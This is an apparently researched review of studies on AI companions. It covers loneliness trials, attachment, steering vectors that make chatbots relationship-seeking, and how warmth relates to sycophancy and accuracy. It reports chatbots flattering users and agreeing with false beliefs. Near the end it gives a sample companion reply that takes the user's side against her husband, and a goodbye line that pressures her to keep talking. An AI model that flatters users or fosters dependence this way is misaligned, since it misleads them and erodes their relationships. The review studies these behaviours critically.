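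A trial could test whether AI companions make people lonelier by raising their expectations of friends or by replacing time with other people. It could ask participants, at the start and after a month, how soon a friend should answer a message about a bad day at work and how many times she should be willing to hear about the same quarrel. If companion users' answers became more demanding, and those whose answers changed most also became lonelier, rising expectations would be a plausible cause. If users became lonelier and ate more dinners alone but their answers stayed the same, less time with other people would be a better explanation.

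### Giving support as well as receiving it

Li proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on expectations. She told UBC that people can get a lot from a chatbot but can't give anything back. Caring for others makes people feel that they matter, and they can't get that feeling from a companion that never needs help.

Her trial offers some support for this. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet only the human partners reduced loneliness. If loneliness fell in proportion to the understanding people received, Sam should have reduced it more. Students were also more likely to return empathy to a person than to Sam.

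This could explain why a chatbot did about as well as a person in De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment but not in the two-week trial. Being heard may be enough to lift someone's mood for a few minutes, but feeling needed probably takes longer because it depends on things like remembering that your partner has an exam on Thursday and asking on Friday how it went.

The students may have done better with each other for other reasons. Someone who learns that a fellow student is also homesick may stop thinking that everyone else has settled in. A student may also value being known by a person who could recognize her on campus. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, made a similar point to Osmonbekov about the French trial, saying that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them. Li's team did not control how much support students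 gave, so the more supportive students may have been those who already got on well with their partner.

Researchers could test whether giving help reduces loneliness by pairing lonely students and, in some pairs, having one student only talk about problems while the other only listens and helps. If the helpers became less lonely than the students they helped, that would be good evidence for Li's explanation. If only the students who received help benefited, the fact that a chatbot doesn't need anything from its user would matter less than she thinks.

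The two explanations also lead to different predictions about companions. If rising expectations are the problem, a companion with less patience and attention should do less damage, because it would set a lower standard. If the problem is that users have nobody to help, making the companion a worse listener would achieve nothing. In that case, users would do better to spend some of their time with people who need them, and an equally attentive companion could help by asking the woman whether she has heard how Dana is.

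## Which users are most affected, and which may benefit?

The trials that measured loneliness reported averages for broad groups of adults or students. A slight average increase in loneliness could mean that nearly everyone became a little lonelier, or that a few people became much lonelier while others benefited. The people most likely to differ from the average are teenagers, those with few friends, those who find social situations difficult, and those who confide a lot in their chatbot.

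### What Character.AI users said and wrote

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. About half had used it for more than a year, and 60% had a partner. The Stanford researchers also paid 237 participants to share their chat histories, a total of 4,664 conversations.

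They identified companionship use in three ways. First, they asked people for their main reason for using chatbots (companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity). Second, they had GPT-4o classify people's descriptions of their favourite chatbot, and someone who called it a friend and a tool counted in both categories. Third, for people who shared their chats, they used language models to find what proportion of the conversations were for companionship. They measured well-being by averaging six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging.

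| How the researchers identified companionship use | Link with well-being | Change in the link with heavier use | Change in the link with more self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Description of favourite chatbot | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of conversations | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | Not estimated |

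All three methods link companionship use to lower well-being. The chat histories are a useful check because they don't depend on how people describe themselves, although people chose which conversations to share. The figures appear to be points on the well-being questionnaire rather than values of Cohen's d.

The −0.48 is also the largest of several possible estimates. It compares companionship users with equally intense chatbot users, with intensity measured by emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent. Intense users reported higher well-being overall, so this comparison makes companionship users look worse. In two models that left intensity out, the gap was about half as large (−0.22 and −0.28).

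Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship has a stronger negative link with well-being among heavier users. The first row of the table supports this, but heavy companionship users had about the same well-being as light ones. Each extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being among people who used chatbots for other reasons, and with almost no difference (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points) among companionship users. Self-disclosure is a clearer warning sign. Among companionship users, each extra standard deviation of self-disclosure went with 0.30 points less well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

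Of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone with suicidal thoughts probably had low well-being before opening the app, which may explain the link between disclosure and low well-being. Stanford (2026) reported that opening up to chatbots had made some people feel worse, but a one-time survey can't show that.

### Do companions help people with few alternatives?

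Zhang and colleagues tested whether people with fewer confidants gain more from a companion. They asked participants how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters, and the link between companionship use and well-being did not vary significantly with the answer. But the estimate was imprecise. For each standard deviation increase in network size, the link might have been anywhere from 0.14 points more negative to 0.28 points more positive, and the link itself was only −0.22 in that model.

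The researchers also found that having more confidants was less strongly tied to well-being among intense users. They suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same result could arise if chatbots help isolated people most. Intense use was associated with 0.36 points more well-being among people with few confidants (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 points more among people with many (one standard deviation above). We can't tell from the survey which interpretation is right.

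Two other surveys found more favourable results. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties, though those who depended on it emotionally were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among lonely people.

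These results don't necessarily contradict the American ones. The Stanford researchers compared companionship users with people who used the same app for other reasons, so they could not tell whether a lonely user would be better off without it. The Guangzhou survey has a different limitation, because an 80-year-old who has learned to chat with an AI may be healthier or get more help from grandchildren than one who hasn't. The surveys make it plausible that isolated people benefit, but only a trial that recruits them could establish that.

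Engagement is a poor substitute for such a trial because it doesn't measure whether users are less lonely. For example, Axios reports that users of ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, interact with it 50 times a day on average, according to its maker.

### Practising on a chatbot

Some people may benefit more from practising conversation with a chatbot than from its company. In a Stanford study described by Axios, autistic adults practised with a specialized chatbot called Noora, and the empathy skills they developed carried over to their interactions with other people. This carryover matters because someone could get better at talking to a chatbot without improving at anything else. Axios does not report how large the improvement was.

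Noora is also a rehearsal tool, not a companion in the usual sense. If a man responds to a friend's bad news by changing the subject, a good practice partner has to point this out, while a sycophantic one would probably tell him that he handled it well. The result therefore supports chatbots that correct their users, but it provides little evidence about what people learn from a companion that always approves.

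*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, in which people became less lonely after a short programme with a social chatbot, and later less socially anxious. People often sign up for such programmes when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway.

A companion might also give someone a private place to explore their identity. A teenager who wonders whether he is gay could tell a chatbot first and work out how to put it before telling a friend. This is plausible because people fear an AI's judgement less than a person's. But researchers do not seem to have measured whether such conversations leave people more settled or make it easier to talk to friends. A chatbot that agrees with everything could also be a poor guide for someone who is unsure, because it would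 support whichever answer they tried.

### Are teenagers' expectations easier to change?

People base their comparison level partly on their past relationships, so a companion should affect it more in someone who has had few. As a rough illustration, suppose a person's comparison level is the average of how well she has been treated in each relationship, scored out of 10. If a woman who has had nine relationships, each scoring 5, starts using a companion that scores 9, her comparison level rises from 5 to 5.4. If a 15-year-old girl who has had one relationship scoring 5 starts using the same companion, hers rises from 5 to 7.

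The girl's standard would also fall faster. One more human relationship worth 5 would bring it to 6.3. The theory therefore predicts bigger swings in teenagers, but these wouldn't necessarily last unless the companion keeps them from forming the next relationship. The argument is stronger for what teenagers expect of a boyfriend than of a listener, because they have already spent years with parents and friends.

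Existing studies of young people do not appear to have tested whether AI companions change what teenagers expect from other people more than they change what adults expect. Researchers would need to measure these expectations in both groups before and after they use a companion, then compare the changes.

The experiment closest to this question measured which of two chatbots young people preferred. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two scripted conversations about a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there for her. In the other, it was kind but explained that AI has no feelings, and talked about students in general. Both encouraged her to raise the problem with her group. The young people felt emotionally closer to the first chatbot (3.62 out of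 5, compared with 2.83) and found it more human (4.03, compared with 3.30).

Participants who preferred the first chatbot had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the second or liked both. This suggests that unhappy teenagers are more drawn to chatbots that offer a relationship. It doesn't show that such chatbots change them more, because participants only read the conversations, once. The first chatbot also praised the pupil more, so participants may have been responding partly to the praise.

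Kim and colleagues report that participants found the two chatbots similarly helpful, but the average ratings differed more for helpfulness (4.29 and 3.88) than for trust (3.95 and 3.64). The more impersonal style may therefore make a chatbot seem less helpful.

Teenagers' own accounts are less controlled but closer to real use. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers' possible overreliance on companions. The posts can't show what the writers would have expected of their friends if they hadn't used a companion.

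The closest evidence on expectations comes from slightly older people. *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a diary and interview study of 16 young adults, found that AI partners raised participants' expectations of future human partners. Participants said this gave them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. A woman whose previous boyfriends were unkind may expect too little of a partner, and higher expectations could protect her from another unkind one. But participants also said they had become less interested in human romance, and they compared the AI relationship to a drug they couldn't quit. They might also have become choosier in their twenties without an AI partner.

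### Does a bond depend on the user or the product?

If some people bond easily with any chatbot, the effects of companions may depend more on who uses them than on which app they choose. Surveys can't easily separate the influence of the user from that of the app, because users choose their own companions. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues therefore gave 110 users of Replika and Character.AI the same plain chatbot. It ran on GPT-4.1, remembered earlier sessions and had no invented personality. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks, and the researchers compared their ratings of it with their earlier ratings of their own companions.

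From the third week, participants' views of the new chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companion. The researchers found this pattern on 16 of 22 measures and concluded that people can develop companionship with as few as four conversations. The weekly figures are less dramatic. On a seven-point scale, attachment to the new chatbot was below attachment to the participant's own companion by:

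| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The gap was nearly as small after the first conversation as after the fourth, so most of the later convergence was a recovery from a poor second week. Perhaps the novelty wore off and people then got used to the chatbot. Some participants also dropped out, leaving 84 in the final week, and those who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to leave. Participants still saw their own companion as much harder to replace, by 0.92 points in the first week and 0.81 in the last.

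In the first week, people who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly, even though it was ordinary. They may already have been in the habit of bonding with chatbots, or they may rate everything highly. Everyone in the study had used companions before, so it can't show how quickly a beginner would form a bond.

### Attachment and addiction

Even if some users bond strongly with AI companions, they may not be attached or addicted in the sense psychologists normally use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of chatbots and social robots and concluded that none establishes true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

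Their standard for attachment has four conditions: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when upset, feeling distressed when separated from them, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. A woman who tells her chatbot about every bad day meets the second condition, but she might not miss it on holiday or feel any braver because of it. Addiction requires losing control of use, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. In one of the 12 studies, 90% of the surveyed students who used Replika felt at least moderately supported by it, but feeling supported doesn't meet either definition.

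The review is also limited because the researchers lost the records of their original database search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they say is not exhaustive. A lack of proof in 12 studies doesn't mean nobody is addicted, particularly if the studies were designed around the wrong questions.

Reviews suggest that many studies confuse attachment to AI with addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* identified eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, five of which used measures based on addiction although they were studying something more like attachment. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers often adapt questionnaires about smartphones or social media, or write their own, and may confuse needing a chatbot for comfort with needing it for work. Hwang and colleagues, for example, adapted questions about Facebook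 addiction, including one about spending a lot of time thinking about or chatting with the companion, which most people who have just fallen in love would also say they do with their partner.

The same problem affects *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* Its survey of 123 Replika users found more signs of dependence, including withdrawal, among people who rated the relationship more highly, but we would expect people to miss a good relationship more than a bad one. It would be a better sign of harm if a user repeatedly tried to cut down, failed, and lost sleep or friends as a result. The young adults who compared their AI partner to a drug may have been describing something like this.

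### Many people slightly, or a few people a lot?

The evidence that vulnerable people seek out companions is stronger than the evidence that companions affect them more. Stressed teenagers preferred the chatbot that offered a relationship, and Dolan cites a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use. But the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots found no larger effects on its main outcomes among people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI. In the Character.AI survey, self-disclosure and intensity of use changed the link between companionship and well-being under only one definition of companionship.

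Harm could be concentrated among vulnerable people even if everyone is equally sensitive to chatbots, because vulnerability leads to heavy use. If each hour with a chatbot makes people lonelier by the same tiny amount, a user who spends four hours a day with it will be affected far more than one who spends ten minutes.

Average effects don't show which users are affected. A trial would find the same average rise in loneliness, 0.06 standard deviations, whether every user became 0.06 lonelier or 5% became 1.2 lonelier and the rest did not change. A rise of 0.06 would be hard for any individual to notice, but the 5% whose loneliness rose by 1.2 would have a serious problem.

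The spread of scores should differ between the two possibilities. If everyone shifts equally, the spread stays the same, but if a typical 5% of users became much lonelier, the standard deviation would grow by about 3%. A trial as large as the French one, with over 12,000 people, would have a fair chance of detecting that increase. Researchers could apply the same check to studies that found no average effect.

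## How do a model's warmth and friendliness change its effects?

Developers can choose how friendly a model is, and Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of that choice in two trials with 3,534 British adults. They varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how much it invited a bond through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user.

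### How a steering vector works

Researchers usually change a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those lists to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction.

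Suppose a list had only two numbers, (3, 5), and the vector for friendliness was (2, −1). Adding the vector gives (5, 4), adding half of it gives (4, 4.5), and subtracting it gives (1, 6). The model's later layers use the new numbers, so its reply is friendlier if the vector was added and colder if it was subtracted. To find the vector, the researchers used almost 16,000 examples, each with one reply that invited a bond and one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoiding ones more likely.

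They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as more relationship-seeking at higher settings but no less coherent.

A steering vector is also harder for users to override than a written instruction. When simulated users asked a chatbot to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Without this stability, some participants could have talked a cold chatbot into being friendly during the month.

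### Moderate friendliness had the largest effects

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings (about 400 people per setting), to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

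The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones in the month-long trial. All ratings are on 100-point scales.

| Rating | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
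| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

People enjoyed the friendly chatbot more than a deliberately cold one and became more attached to it, but they didn't find it more helpful. This comparison leaves out the model's ordinary manner, and making an ordinary chatbot friendlier would probably have smaller effects.

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the 0.5 setting and were lower at 1. With only five settings tested, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive emotion and claims of lived experience put people off, as robots that look almost human do. *CompanionSim* (2026) offers some support. In its sample from four countries, overt companionship behaviours, such as claiming a personal relationship, slightly lowered ratings of likability and trust.

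A company therefore has little to gain from making its model as effusive as possible. But people became most attached to the model at the setting they enjoyed most, so a company that adjusts its model only for enjoyment may increase attachment without meaning to.

Memory, which the three-week trial of sycophancy could not test, mattered much less than friendliness. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory did not make it more appealing and had few other effects. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, friendly chatbots seemed more personalized than cold ones, so a friendly manner may give users much of the feeling of being known even without memory.

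### Liking it less and wanting it more

The friendly chatbot's advantage shrank with use. In the first session, people rated it 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly chatbot fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold one rose by 0.19. So about half of the change came from people finding the friendly chatbot less engaging, and the rest came from people finding the cold one more engaging.

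People's reactions to single replies overstate how much users will enjoy a model's friendliness after a month, which is a problem for developers who train models on those reactions. The same might be true of sycophancy, since the people who preferred a sycophantic chatbot had tried it for only three turns.

Although the friendly chatbot became less engaging, people did not become less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after she has stopped enjoying them.

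The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, which is how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster at the friendlier ones. People felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the friendlier chatbots, whereas people in the three-week trial of sycophancy felt more understood over time. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical of companions.

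Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant for good, not just until Monday as in earlier weeks. People may therefore have been reacting to the loss of the chatbot rather than reporting an attachment that had grown steadily all month. Some may also have been sad that the paid study was over, since 93% said they had enjoyed taking part, but that can't explain why people with friendly chatbots felt sadder than people with cold ones.

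Two other measures suggest that people wanted more contact. After a month with a friendly chatbot, people were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship, whereas a single session with one had no significant effect on this a month later. At the end, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Goodbyes are an ambiguous sign of attachment, because they were also common at the coldest setting, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye at that setting felt worse about the AI afterwards.

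### How many people does friendliness harm?

An average across users may not show that some people come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treated the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. To show how much friendliness contributed, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine:

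number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fitted the dependency pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with friendly chatbots fitted the pattern, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one. It was about one more person in every 11, or 9 percentage points (roughly 27% compared with 18%).

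Both numbers are imprecise. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. For friendliness alone, the p-value of 0.025 means that a conventional 95% range for the difference runs from about zero to 9 points, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or so high that friendliness hardly matters. The evidence for the combination is stronger (p = 0.002), and its number needed to harm is plausibly between about 7 and 35.

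"Harm" is also a strong word for this pattern. The classification depends on the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as showing signs of dependency. They need not have lost sleep, neglected friends or tried to stop using the chatbot. The friendly chatbot also started with higher ratings, which left more room for them to fall. A cold chatbot that people found dull at first could easily become more likeable, and its users would then stay out of the dependency group even if they had become just as attached.

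### No lasting benefit to health

The friendly chatbot showed no clear health benefit over the cold one, which makes people's growing attachment to it more worrying. After a month, the two groups did not differ in emotional health, which mainly covered well-being, depression and anxiety (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.05). They also did not differ significantly in social health, which covered loneliness and social connections (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These ranges are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects, unlike those in most of the trials on loneliness. Friendly chatbots did leave people in a slightly better mood just after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

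These results compare chatbots with different manners, so they don't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. The large French trial left open whether its participants became lonelier because of the AI or because of the daily attention to their problems. The British trial helps with this question because everyone in it talked to an AI, and people assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to policy debates (by 0.06 standard deviations).

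The topic seems to matter, perhaps because debating policy helped people rather than because dwelling on problems harmed them. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up in about the same emotional health as people who had only one session, while those who debated policy ended up slightly better off. This comparison is weaker because it is between the two trials and therefore not randomized.

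### What the trials did not ask about other people

The researchers in both trials asked participants about loneliness and social connections, but not how attentive a friend should be, how satisfied they were with their partner or how they would judge another person's reply. A woman could come to expect much more of her husband and still report the same number of friends. We therefore can't tell from the null result for social health whether friendliness raises users' comparison level.

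The trials show that friendliness affects whether people put AI in a separate category from humans, a separation that might protect their friends from being compared with it. Friendly chatbots shifted people towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. This was one of the largest effects in the study, although most people still leaned towards "tool". People with friendly chatbots also scored 11 points higher on how conscious AI seemed to them and 5 points higher on belief that it really is conscious. If people mainly compare things they consider similar, a friendlier chatbot should be more likely to change how they judge their friends, whether through contrast or assimilation. Nobody appears to have tested this with different levels of friendliness.

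### Are models becoming friendlier?

Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release. The median 2025 model matched a steering setting of 0.28, a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to the setting with the strongest effects. The prompts came from the test set for the steering vector, so they may bring out more relationship-seeking than everyday requests do.

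A newer study, *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026), compared eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with human volunteers and workers whose replies appear in a collection of emotional support conversations. Other AI models judged the replies and scored all eight models higher than the humans for agreement and for encouraging the user to keep talking. Scores for human-like self-presentation ranged from below the human level to well above it. Relationship-seeking may therefore not rise in every respect as models improve, but the study compared the models at only one time, so it can't show whether the overall increase has continued.

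Kwok and colleagues also found that the models adjusted differently from humans when a user moved on from a painful subject. In one simulated conversation, a student told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then turned to practical matters. Several messages later, when the student mentioned looking for the project's marking criteria, the model brought up the panic attacks again and suggested asking a trusted adult for help. Some users would find this caring and others intrusive, but Kwok and colleagues did not ask users which approach they preferred.

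### Can a model be warm without agreeing?

The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, although the trials used a slightly narrower range of settings. People with friendlier chatbots were therefore probably also talking to more agreeable ones, and agreement may explain some of their attachment. Warmth doesn't require bids for a relationship, since a good nurse can be warm without telling patients that she missed them, but the vector combined the two.

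*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether training for warmth alone makes models agree more with users. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and then asked them questions with known answers.

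The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, rising to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. For example, if a user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model might sympathize and agree.

When users stated a false belief, the models trained to be warm had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. The gap was about 7 points even when users stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points seem to come from extra agreement. The other 7 reflect a general loss of accuracy. The warm style included "validating language", so the training may have taught some agreement directly.

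In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged the idea that warmth caused the errors (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*). They argued that training on chatty conversations might make a model less accurate whatever their tone. To test this, they trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, using either the original replies or warm versions. The table shows how often each model correctly answered questions about common misconceptions.

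| Model | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 70% | 71% |

On this test, the original replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. Results on other tests were mixed. For example, the warm replies damaged Llama's and Qwen's knowledge of trivia more than the original replies did, but damaged DeepSeek's less.

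Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used a different control for the effects of training. They trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models were about as accurate as before or better. Model size may explain why this result differs from that of Shi's team, who used models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models trained on cold replies were much larger, and small models may lose accuracy after almost any such training. But a concise style may also help a model answer correctly, so training the larger models on the replies before they were rewritten would be a fairer test.

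The challenge is weaker for sycophancy than for accuracy. Before any extra training, all three of Shi's models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time, so warmth could hardly increase the rate. The researchers also tried matching the tone to the task, with firm replies to users seeking agreement and warm replies to users in distress. Llama's rate of sycophantic answers fell from about 96% to 90%, but the firm examples also showed the model how to disagree, so the improvement can't be attributed to tone alone.

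Neither study shows that warmth must lead to agreement. *FIGS* (2026) tests whether measures of sycophancy can distinguish warmth from agreement, using 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. In each pair, one reply reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other simply agrees with the user. The scorer from an existing benchmark, ELEPHANT, flagged some replies as sycophantic that were only warm. Kwok and colleagues used ELEPHANT for some of their measures, so part of the validation they found in current models may just be warmth. Their separate measure of agreement does not depend on ELEPHANT.

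How people use a model may also link warmth and agreement. Northeastern University (2026) reports that Sean Kelley and Christoph Riedl found a chatbot's sycophancy depends heavily on how personal its relationship with the user is. A companion would then probably agree more than the same model used as a professional adviser, even without special training.

Users respond differently to a chatbot's agreement depending on its manner. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Each chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and either adopted the participant's view or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

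| Manner | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

People found a complimentary chatbot less authentic when it agreed with them, but a neutral one more authentic, and perceived authenticity was linked to trust. Perhaps people become suspicious when a chatbot both praises them and changes its position to match theirs, but take agreement in a businesslike tone for an honest opinion. If so, making a sycophantic model less warm could make its agreement more persuasive.

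The result is tentative, because the effect was small (p = 0.033) and the conversations lasted about six minutes. The complimentary chatbots were also told to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", even when they went on to present both sides, so they expressed agreement as well as warmth. Most people also have less at stake in an opinion about driverless cars than in a quarrel with a friend. Someone upset about such a quarrel may be less suspicious of a chatbot that comforts them and takes their side.

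## What character should a companion model have?

Developers can make a model warm without making it agree with everything. Researchers and companies have made five main suggestions for companion models: stay warm but stop agreeing automatically, challenge users more, state plainly that an AI gives up nothing by listening, encourage users to turn to other people, and let users leave without pressure. Experiments give some support to dropping automatic agreement and to letting users leave, while the other three suggestions rest mostly on argument.

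Suppose Maya has had a bad day at work, and her husband Tom looks at his phone while she tells him about it. She writes to her companion that it listens better than he ever has. A sycophantic companion might reply:

> "That sounds so lonely. You deserve someone who cares about what you have to say, and Tom obviously doesn't. I love hearing about your day, and I'll never be too tired to listen. Tell me what else he did."

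A companion that followed the suggestions might reply:

> "That sounds lonely, especially after a day like that. I can't tell whether Tom wasn't interested or was worn out. What happens when he's the one who wants to talk? It's easy for me to listen because I don't get tired and haven't had a day of my own. Does he know you'd like him to put the phone down and ask you questions? If not, I can help you work out how to tell him."

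When Maya writes that she is going to bed, the sycophantic companion might answer, "Already? You haven't told me how it ended." The other might answer, "Sleep well. I hope tomorrow's better."

### Sympathy without a verdict

Both replies begin with the same sympathy, but only the first passes judgement on Tom. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction for users in distress. It asks models to affirm what a user feels without affirming baseless beliefs. OpenAI wrote this with delusions in mind, but it also applies to marriages like Maya's, since she certainly feels lonely but the model doesn't know whether Tom cares.

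The best evidence for this change comes from the three-week trial, in which users of the sycophantic chatbot had lower social satisfaction. But the drop was too small and uncertain to show that the change would make much difference.

Developers can at least make a model less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used Claude to classify about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It rated Claude as sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. A common failure was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Users argued with Claude more often about relationships (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas), and across all subjects Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they argued (18% compared with 9%).

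Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations that put the model under the same kinds of pressure, had it produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them. In relationship conversations, the resulting model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. The company tested it on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and had it continue from their replies as if they were its own. This test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, but it may also exaggerate the improvement. If researchers pick conversations because an old model did badly in them, a second attempt will usually go better even if nothing has changed.

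Anthropic acknowledges that it changed other things between the two models and can't say how much the new training contributed. It also measured only sycophancy, so the results don't show whether users found the new model as warm as the old one or got on better with their partners.

Removing phrases like "you're right" would not be enough to prevent sycophancy. According to Stanford University (2026), the models that Cheng and colleagues tested rarely told users explicitly that they were right. One user asked whether it was wrong to have told a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they were not. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants could not tell which replies were overly agreeable, so a developer who relies on users to report sycophancy will probably miss much of it.

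### Does friction from a machine teach people anything?

The question about what happens when Tom wants to talk is meant to be slightly uncomfortable. Maya may realize that she looks at her phone too.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends this kind of discomfort in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside Cheng and colleagues' experiments. People who ask others for advice sometimes hear that they have behaved badly. Perry told Scientific American (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*) that this friction doesn't feel good, "but we learn from it". She argues that someone who gets only distorted feedback knows less and less about how to deal with other people.

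Perry's argument is about friction between people. A developer could conclude from it either that a companion should provide some friction itself or that it should encourage users to return to the people who already provide it.

Whether a companion can supply useful friction depends on its purpose. If Maya needs information, a machine may do as well as a friend, because a question can remind her of something she overlooked no matter who asks it. Disagreement from an AI can also affect what people intend to do, as the apology letters in Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed.

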